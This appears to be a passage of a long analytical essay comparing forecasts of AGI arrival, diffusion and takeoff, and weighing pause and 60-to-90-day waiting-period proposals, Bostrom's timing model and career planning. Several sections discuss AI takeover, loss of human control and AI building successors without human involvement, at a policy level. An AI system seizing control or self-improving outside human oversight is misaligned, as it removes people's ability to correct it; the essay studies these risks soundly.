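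Developers may also need real-world experience to improve their products. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved with practice, but this took more than two decades because companies had to show their cars were reasonably safe before putting many more on the road. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

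Narayanan updated the argument in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave at a machine learning conference in July. He thinks the slowest stage has barely begun even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing and delivering it, and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding and debugging instant and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

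Medicine, another of his examples, shows that a long delay is different from a slow pace. New treatments often need 10–15 years of clinical trials. If a drug takes five years to discover and 12 to test, AI that made discovery instant would reduce the total from 17 years to 12. But if AI also found ten times as many promising drugs, and hospitals had the money and volunteers to test them all, patients would notice little for 12 years and then get ten times as many new drugs every year. Narayanan is right that AI can't easily shorten the delay, but Cotra measures the pace, which could still increase greatly after that.

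They also consider different fields. Cotra chose ones where engineers can do most of their testing on objects. Narayanan and Kapoor take many of their examples from hospitals, courts and roads, where a failed experiment can hurt someone. Batteries could improve very quickly while courts keep working much as they do now.

### Who has to adopt AI first?

Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Many doctors and legal professionals have started using AI without waiting for their employers. Hospitals may spend years deciding whether to buy a prediction tool, but in one study 76% of doctors said they were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of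 legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new AI available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how long they use it and for what. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

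Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the measure. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Alexander rightly replies that hours are a poor measure too, because one short session can affect an important decision. But neither measure shows how many decisions people would have made differently without AI.

More importantly, Alexander argues that AI could become dangerous without spreading through the whole economy. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. If they can use it to automate their own research, they could reach superintelligence while most hospitals and factories have hardly changed. Alexander admits that robots and factories face more barriers, but he expects superintelligence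 to help with those too, for instance by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy.

On one view, a few companies adopt AI, it becomes superintelligent, and it then speeds up its own adoption everywhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the last step because they think the main obstacles to adoption lie outside AI systems and that better technical design can't remove them.

Alexander also questions how fixed these obstacles are. Teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so he sees no reason why AI should always need decades of data. This is a good answer where slow learning is what delays AI, but it is less convincing where people want proof, since regulators may want to see millions of safe miles however quickly the car learned to drive.

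### Estimates of the diffusion gap

Alexander forecasts the length of the diffusion gap, which runs from when AI *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it *does* at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He gives no useful figure for 75%, because by then he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

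Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way, so he halves the figure to about 10 years. The gap could be shorter because AI can help firms adopt it. A company that bought computers also had to hire people to install, secure and maintain them, but AGI could do this work itself and even plan the training of human staff. The main reason to expect a longer gap is regulation. Alexander thinks this is a very strong argument, but he notes that regulation delayed Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

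Alexander's "ten years" and Narayanan's "decades" start from different dates. Alexander counts from AGI, which arrives in 2031 in his most likely scenario, and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Narayanan counts from the present. He thinks that AI's economic potential already exists and that people will remove the barriers over the next couple of decades, which points to the mid-2040s. Their dates for a transformed economy may be less than ten years apart.

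Narayanan and Alexander expect different economies at the end, though. Narayanan thinks people will keep working by directing and checking machines, much as a crane operator does. Alexander expects superintelligence by about the time AI does half the jobs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that even Narayanan's future isn't very normal. In an interview, Narayanan described AI systems that could make most or all of the big decisions for human chief executives, and the post questions whether such systems could fall far short of AGI.

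Physical work could take longer still. In Patel's November debate, Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, but his median for full automation is 2040.

### What the two teams agreed about the years to 2029

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and their *AI 2027* coauthor Thomas Larsen to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

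Both teams defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until roughly that point, and that the result would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

| What both teams expected | By when | How it looks in December 2026 |
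|---|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Plausible |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Doubtful, and perhaps already wrong |
| People will still do most jobs | Early 2029 | True so far |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors have changed their minds |

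They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits, more expertise in government and not giving AI control of critical systems. They all thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

The agreement about when strong AGI would arrive was weak from the start. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, so they said they agreed "only barely" that it would probably not come before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

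The main remaining disagreement was about how to build strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought AI companies could do it largely by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a company could build it in a laboratory. They thought that whether an AI counts as strong AGI depends on its environment as well as its design, and that developers would have to learn from the real world at the pace it allows. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts superintelligence that emerges in relative isolation with progress through "rough-and-tumble feedback loops" between research and use.

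Both teams had accepted the same definition of strong AGI but disagreed about what would produce it, so their disagreement doesn't come from confusing different durations. Their answers do imply different orders of events. If a laboratory can build strong AGI, most of AI's spread through the economy comes afterwards. If developers need decades of real-world use to build it, much of that spread comes first, and the world could be transformed quite soon after strong AGI arrives.

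Dwarkesh Patel has since defended the idea that laboratories can do most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a comment by Cindy Wu, who thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measurable ones, gathering data, and building environments for AI to learn from. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

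He also cites a study he funded that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. This work required expertise only in machine learning, so AI might be able to do it too.

This is useful evidence about general language ability, but weaker evidence about the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A better filter can't recover what experienced nurses know if nobody has written it down. Patel would need to show that an AI could pick this up quickly once it started work, as a new nurse does.

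### How the shared predictions have fared

The forecast about benchmarks looks safe. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The two teams had cautiously predicted only that AI might master such tests by 2027 or 2028. They disagreed about what success would mean, and high scores alone can't settle that disagreement.

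The prediction about science has fared worse. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, and has produced hundreds of other important results. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. If answering a hard question counts as discovering new science, the prediction failed more than two years early. It may still come true if the AI also has to choose the question or if mathematics doesn't count as science, but the two teams didn't specify either condition.

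AI's skills are still very uneven, as both teams expected. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, so the teams no longer agree about strong AGI. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows that every *AI 2027* author expects AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. That milestone is close but not identical to strong AGI. If the two are treated as the same, then over about twelve months Lifland's date moved more than six years earlier.

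Narayanan has slightly changed his view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to it, but acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan called it achievable in the lab. But he warned that the term covers anything from automatically testing small model changes to replacing the creativity of the world's AI researchers. He also argued that self-improvement doesn't automatically lead to humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence.

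The two teams' forecasts therefore now diverge before 2029. If a company automates its research in 2027 and strong AGI follows within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about how quickly AI can advance inside the laboratory. If the company's AI keeps getting better at tasks that a computer can check but not at most other work, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Neither result would directly show how quickly hospitals or factories change.

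### What slow adoption is evidence of

AI is still a small part of most people's work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of the year, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Only a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

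After Patel forecast superintelligence by 2030, a reader called Jim doubted that Patel had "a real job" where he used AI every day, because Jim had one and saw no sign of such progress. Patel largely agreed about the present. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, partly because it can't learn on the job as they do. But AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so AI could become very good at it while remaining poor at most other jobs. It could then make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and by the end of that year AI would be good at other jobs too.

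If Patel is right, Jim's experience is no evidence against a fast takeoff, because Jim's job would look much the same until shortly before the end. But then Patel can't use ordinary workplaces as evidence for his forecast either, and has to rely on what happens inside AI companies. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people often confuse the speed at which models improve with the speed at which they affect the economy.

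Slow adoption does not favour Narayanan and Kapoor over *AI 2027*, because both sides had agreed beforehand that AI would spread gradually until roughly the arrival of strong AGI. The adoption figures for 2026 are stronger evidence against the view that today's chatbots would transform the economy by themselves.

Narayanan's research suggests that some of the delay comes from unreliable models rather than slow diffusion. His team tested models released over about two years by three leading companies and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that is 70% accurate completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, a firm can safely give it those 70, but if it could fail unpredictably on any of the 100, somebody has to check them all.

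If employers hold back because AI fails unpredictably, then it can't yet do the job, and Alexander's diffusion gap hasn't started. This unreliability is a good reason to expect AGI later than benchmark scores suggest, but it is much weaker evidence of how long employers would hesitate to use an AI that was as reliable as their staff. The AI Futures Project can't use the rapid spread of chatbots to show that they would hesitate only briefly, because a lawyer risks almost nothing by trying a chatbot but could lose their licence by handing it a case.

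Better evidence would come from tasks that AI has been able to do well for years. Narayanan points to translation, where AI was almost as good as people nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. He suggests this is partly because the potential demand for translation is almost unlimited. If so, the number of translators doesn't show how far AI has spread, because AI could be doing most of the world's translation while as many people as ever work on the rest. Similarly, AI might do half of all knowledge work long before half of knowledge workers lose their jobs, if they ever do.

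## Which duration does a pause, a delay or a career plan depend on?

Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to decide which period to lengthen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project a day later, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. But Lifland also welcomes Amodei's main practical proposal, a waiting period on the use of new models in AI research. The waiting period would mostly lengthen takeoff, while a pause now would lengthen the time to human-level AI, so a government could adopt both.

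| Proposal | Effect on the durations | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Build human-level AI soon, before spare computing power piles up | Shortens the time to human-level AI in the hope of lengthening takeoff | Waiting would make takeoff faster, and time during takeoff is worth more |
| Stop AI research now and negotiate | Lengthens the time to human-level AI | Rival countries agree before they catch up |
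| Stop improving algorithms until companies can prevent theft | Lengthens the time to human-level AI and keeps a later slowdown possible | Companies can fix their security while the pause holds |
| Delay the use of each new model in AI research | Mostly lengthens takeoff | New models speed up research much more than old ones do |
| Limit how far superintelligence gets ahead of people | Lengthens takeoff | Someone can measure the gap and enforce the limit |
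| Reach human-level AI quickly, then pause before deploying it fully | Shortens the time to human-level AI and lengthens the period after it | The developer can still afford to wait |

### Starting early in order to go slowly later

In 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case for this view that its two writers could find, though they are outsiders and don't fully accept it.

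People often argue that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer because it leaves more time to respond. Such a takeoff also lets researchers use each generation of AI to help align the next, which is easier if the next one isn't too far ahead.

A slow takeoff must also be more likely if it starts soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were building the most advanced AI, and most accepted that it was risky. They had a better chance of agreeing to slow down than a larger, more varied group would have later. Delay might also create a *compute overhang*, a supply of computing power much larger than developers are using to build AI. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts five years while the supply of AI chips doubles every year. When the ban ends, companies have 32 times as many chips and can make five years' worth of increases in training compute at once. They can also run 32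 times as many copies of any AI that can do research.

An early start would still not be worthwhile if a month before takeoff were as useful as a month during it, so supporters of the argument have to show that the later months are more useful. During takeoff, researchers can test safety methods on very powerful systems, governments can regulate existing AI systems, and people can adapt to AI by using it. Those months also have to be enough to make AI safe, which depends on how hard alignment is.

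In a comment on the essay, one reader roughly estimated that if algorithms and hardware contribute equally to progress, a six-month pause in AI research would stop only half of it. Hardware would keep improving during the pause and make later progress take three months less, so people would gain six months now and lose three near the dangerous level. Another reader guessed that a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research as a month before it. Together, these guesses imply that the pause would gain the equivalent of 6 pre-takeoff months of alignment research and lose the equivalent of 30. If chips also stopped improving during the pause, it would lose nothing.

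The argument therefore depends heavily on hardware. One commenter thought chip production would be easier to slow than software, because its supply chain is fragile and spans several countries. Critics pointed out that Altman later sought money for AI chip manufacturing, which would add to the computing power he argued was a danger. An early AGI might also face an overhang, because in 2023 companies could still increase their spending on computing power many times over, which would have left an AGI built soon afterwards plenty of room to expand.

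A more basic objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have some control only over how soon AGI arrives. A company that hurries towards AGI expecting a slow takeoff, and is wrong, will have less time both before AGI and during takeoff. Hurrying can also make rivals hurry, as some readers thought the release of ChatGPT had done, which weakens the argument that coordination would be easy.

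Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists recommend once climate change becomes a real threat. The plan has a weak point, because a company that hurries now in order to slow down later must slow down just when speed is most profitable.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), like the AI Futures Project's model, points to a slower takeoff if AI arrives late, because difficult improvements would slow both the path to human-level AI and the takeoff after it. This is compatible with OpenAI's overhang argument, which is about the effects of a deliberate delay. A late arrival would be evidence that AI is hard to build, and therefore that takeoff will be slower, but a government ban on training runs would delay AI without making it any harder to build.

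OpenAI now puts more emphasis on slowing down. It had already said in a 2023 statement that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. But he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

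OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and people become more capable. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Rising limits could still slow takeoff, but probably only if someone other than the developer decides when to raise them.

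OpenAI's change of emphasis is compatible with its 2023 argument. If takeoff is now beginning, these are the months that the company wanted to save for later, and the same reasoning favours moving slowly now.

### A wait between one model and the next

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. To slow them down, he proposed in November that a company be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building generation after generation of successors without human involvement.

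If AI contributed nothing to AI research, this rule would not delay human-level AI at all. Its effect grows as AI does more of the work. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them:

delay = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days. The delay is about 5 days if the new model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows development most when AI makes large leaps. The delays add up, because the company has to wait again after each new model.

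Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every small improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by about 3.5 to 5 months. Some of the delay comes before SAR because AI already speeds up research. The rest comes after SAR and lengthens the takeoff.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Gould and Bostock contrast this with Amodei's remark in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. It would probably require a longer one, because in their results the delay gained per day of waiting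 falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait (37 days in total) to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei says the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models.

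Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The length of an interruption can therefore be a poor guide to how much time it gains.

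### Pausing before takeoff

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks people need many years, not months, to learn how to make superintelligence safe. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause immediately, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would restart development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

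Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Sorting the proposals by duration doesn't settle the disagreement over a pause. Someone who thinks alignment needs one more year may be satisfied with a longer takeoff at the leading companies, but someone who thinks it needs ten years will want other countries to stop too.

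Paul Christiano wants a narrower pause. In Patel's summary of his view, companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, since a theft during takeoff could leave them unable to slow down. In Mowshowitz's summary, alignment must be ready too. If security takes six to twelve months to fix and alignment takes five years, the pause would last six to twelve months under Patel's version and five years under Mowshowitz's. Companies could keep adding computers during a pause on algorithms alone, so the longer pause could build up a larger overhang.

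Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, partly because he thinks a software explosion in the next three years is unlikely. Another reason, judging by the subtitle Patel gave their conversation, is that "people still won't understand what's at stake". A pause that early could use up political support before governments knew what to do with the time. Like OpenAI in 2023, Erdil expects later time to be worth more. This is a good reason to delay a *short* pause, provided people come to understand the danger before the point of no return. It is a weaker objection to Lifland's plan, in which the pause is supposed to help persuade other governments and continues while they negotiate.

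Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a pause lasting an extremely long time is low, though some opponents worry that it might never end. She compares their worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, many people will have strong reasons to restart development, so a pause that ends too early seems more likely than one that lasts for centuries.

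### Fast to the harbour, slow to the dock

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom treats delay before AGI and delay after it as separate choices. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

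Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it. Under its assumptions, launching raises people's life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97%. At that risk, life expectancy stays the same only if survivors live about 33 times as long as they otherwise would, perhaps 1,300 years instead of 40. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for quality of life, progress in safety, and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many.

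The best time to pause might be after AGI, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay saves lives overall only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Suppose a year of safety research before AGI reduces the risk by 0.5 points, because researchers don't have the dangerous system to study. Suppose also that the first year of research after AGI reduces it by 5 points, the second by 1 and the third by 0.3. The best plan is then to build AGI without delay and pause for two years afterwards. If a year of research before AGI would instead reduce the risk by 2 points, delaying AGI would also be worthwhile.

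This calculation, like Bostrom's models, includes only people who already exist. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering other factors. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, both before and after AGI.

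The strategy also depends on developers being able to stop once they have AGI. If a rival is two months behind or a thief already has a copy, the planned two-year pause may last two months. Bostrom warns in his abstract that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Lifland calls for a pause now partly because he thinks governments can't safely leave the negotiations until developers have AGI.

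### Which deadline matters for a career?

People planning their careers often ask when AGI will arrive, but they need to know more than that date. Someone worried about keeping a job should also consider the diffusion gap, because an employer may need people for years after AI could replace them. Someone who wants to reduce AI risk needs to know whether their work will have an effect before the point of no return.

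Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date it asks how much good a person or funder could do *if* that date turned out to be right, which it calls leverage. It considers two kinds of impact:

impact on takeover = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover

impact on the future's course = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

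People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because the risk is higher and fewer people are preparing for them. Forethought replies that longer timelines give the field time to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. But the extra growth may accomplish less than this suggests, since governments and other donors will probably have started working on the same problems by then.

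Forethought also estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027. A later date gives society more time to prevent a few people from seizing power. But authoritarian states such as China may have much more influence by 2045, and Forethought estimates that such a future would be 55–90% more valuable with full automation in 2035 than in 2045.

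A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well until new organisations have had time to grow. Forethought therefore concludes that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Direct work has more leverage in the earlier part of that range, and funding in the later part. Work to improve a future without takeover has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

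Leverage doesn't account for how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 case and one in the 2035 case, and a future without takeover is 1.4 times as valuable in the later case. Their leverage is 2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. If they consider 2035 twice as likely, the weighted figures are 2 for 2027 and 2.8 for 2035, so they should plan mainly for 2035. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and the estimates of the future's value are especially speculative.

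A five-year project shows how much the forecast can matter. Suppose a team starts work in January 2027 on a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI and expects to finish by January 2032. Under a short forecast, results published in January 2028 have a 90% chance of arriving before the point of no return, but those published in January 2032 have only a 30% chance. Under a long forecast, the chances are 98% and 82%. The team could publish everything at the end, which would be worth 100 if it arrived in time. Or it could publish a cruder version after one year, worth 36, and the rest at the end, worth 54, if each arrived in time. The two parts total 90 rather than 100 because of the extra work.

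| Plan | Expected value under the short forecast | Expected value under the long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything in January 2032 | 30 | 82 |
| Publish a crude version in January 2028 and the rest in January 2032 | 49 | 80 |

Publishing early gains about 19 points under the short forecast and loses about 2 under the long one. The team should publish early if they give the short forecast more than about a 12% chance of being right, even if the argument between people like Kokotajlo and Erdil remains unsettled.

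Using a median date as a deadline could mislead the team. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which seems to leave eight years to spare, but he also gives a 10–20% chance of a software explosion by late 2029, before the project ends. It would also be a mistake to abandon the project because AI research may become fully automated in 2027, since a project that finishes in early 2032 can still help if the point of no return comes in 2034. But the team should consider whether AI will be able to do the later stages in weeks by the time they reach them. If so, they should start with the parts that AI can't speed up, such as persuading companies to share data and try the method.

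Amodei's waiting period would hardly change this plan, because a delay of about four months is short compared with five years. An international slowdown of several years could give the team time to finish even under the short forecast.

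## How can a forecast say exactly which duration it means?

Forecasters can make clear which duration they mean by filling in a template:

*If [condition], the time from [start event] to [end event] has a 10% chance of being under [a], a 50% chance of being under [b] and a 90% chance of being under [c].*

Each event also needs a test that outsiders can apply, such as a panel's vote or a published statistic. If the forecast is about a date, the start event is the day of the forecast. Anyone who gives a 15% chance that the end event will never happen should say so and leave [c] blank, because the probability that the event has happened by a given date never reaches 90%.

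The table uses the template, with invented numbers, to turn three common statements into forecasts that other people can check or dispute.

| | "AGI by 2030" | "A 20% chance of doom" | "I expect a slow takeoff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start event | Today | Today | AI can do all of a leading company's AI research |
| End event | AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks | AIs take control of every major government | Physical technology advances ten times as fast as it did from 2016 to 2026 |
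| Test | Most members of a named expert panel agree | No government manages to overrule the AIs for five years | Start: evaluators inside the company confirm it. End: batteries improve as much in one year as they did from 2016 to 2026 |
| Probability | 50% before 1 January 2031 | 20% before 1 January 2051 | 25% within two years, 50% within six, 75% within twenty |
| Condition | Nobody deliberately slows AI research | Companies keep spending the same share of their budgets on safety | No government restricts the use of AI in science |

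"By 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and the speaker might have had a 50% or a 90% chance in mind. The second speaker turns out to mean loss of control and would need a separate forecast for deaths. The five-year test replaces "permanently" because nobody could check whether a loss of control was permanent. The third speaker gives a 25% chance that takeoff will last less than two years, which the word "slow" didn't convey. The event they use to mark the end of takeoff follows Cotra's advice to judge takeoff by what AI achieves in the physical world.

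Outsiders can also make someone else's vague forecast precise. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research gave the term a testable definition and put the chance of AI meeting it by then at about 6%.

A forecast needs to specify its conditions as carefully as the event it predicts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project assumed in its forecasts that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. In November Lifland and colleagues assumed only that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If investors stopped paying for data centres, the August condition would fail, but the November one would arguably still hold.

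### Why separate medians mislead

Subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong length for takeoff, and adding median durations can give the wrong total. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that human-level AI is one year away and a 40% chance that it is ten years away, and gives the same odds for the length of takeoff. Both medians are one year, and adding them puts superintelligence two years away. But if the durations are independent, the median total is 11 years. There is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both durations are short, for a total of two years, a 48% chance that exactly one is long, for a total of 11, and a 16% chance that both are long, for a total of 20.

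Adding the two medians would give the correct median for the total if the two durations always rose and fell together. Averages can always be added, but a small chance of a very long delay can dominate an average, and the average is infinite if the event may never happen.

The durations may also depend on each other. Suppose another forecaster gives even odds to two futures. In one, human-level AI arrives in 2 years and takeoff lasts half a year. In the other, it arrives in 12 years and takeoff lasts 6 years. A reader who sees only the separate odds for each duration and treats them as independent will assign probability to two other futures that the forecaster thinks impossible.

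| Time to human-level AI | Takeoff | Time to superintelligence | Forecaster's probability | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 0% | 25% |
| 12 years | 0.5 years | 12.5 years | 0% | 25% |
| 12 years | 6 years | 18 years | 50% | 25% |

The average time to superintelligence is 10.25 years either way, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. But the reader gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving within five years, while the forecaster gives it 50%. If human-level AI arrived in two years, a government that had made the same mistake would think it had an even chance of six more years to respond, when the forecaster would expect six months.

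Forecasters also disagree about whether early arrival goes with a fast takeoff or a slow one. Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the AI Futures Project's model, but Kokotajlo suspects that a late arrival could lead to an extremely fast takeoff. If the second forecaster shared his suspicion, they might pair arrival in 2 years with a 6-year takeoff, and arrival in 12 years with a half-year takeoff. Superintelligence would then arrive in 8 or 12.5 years instead of 2.5 or 18, although the odds for each duration would be the same.

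### What forecasting platforms ask about gaps

Some forecasting platforms have questions about the gap itself. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be …* (casens, 2021) asks for the time between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In mid-2026 the median was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about 8 months to almost ten years.

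| Date of the forecasts | Median date for weak AGI | Median months from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | 42.2 |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | 32.6 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 28.1 |

Metaculus users' forecast date for weak AGI moved by only a month in that time, but the takeoff they expected became a third shorter. Someone who followed only the dates would have missed the change in expected takeoff.

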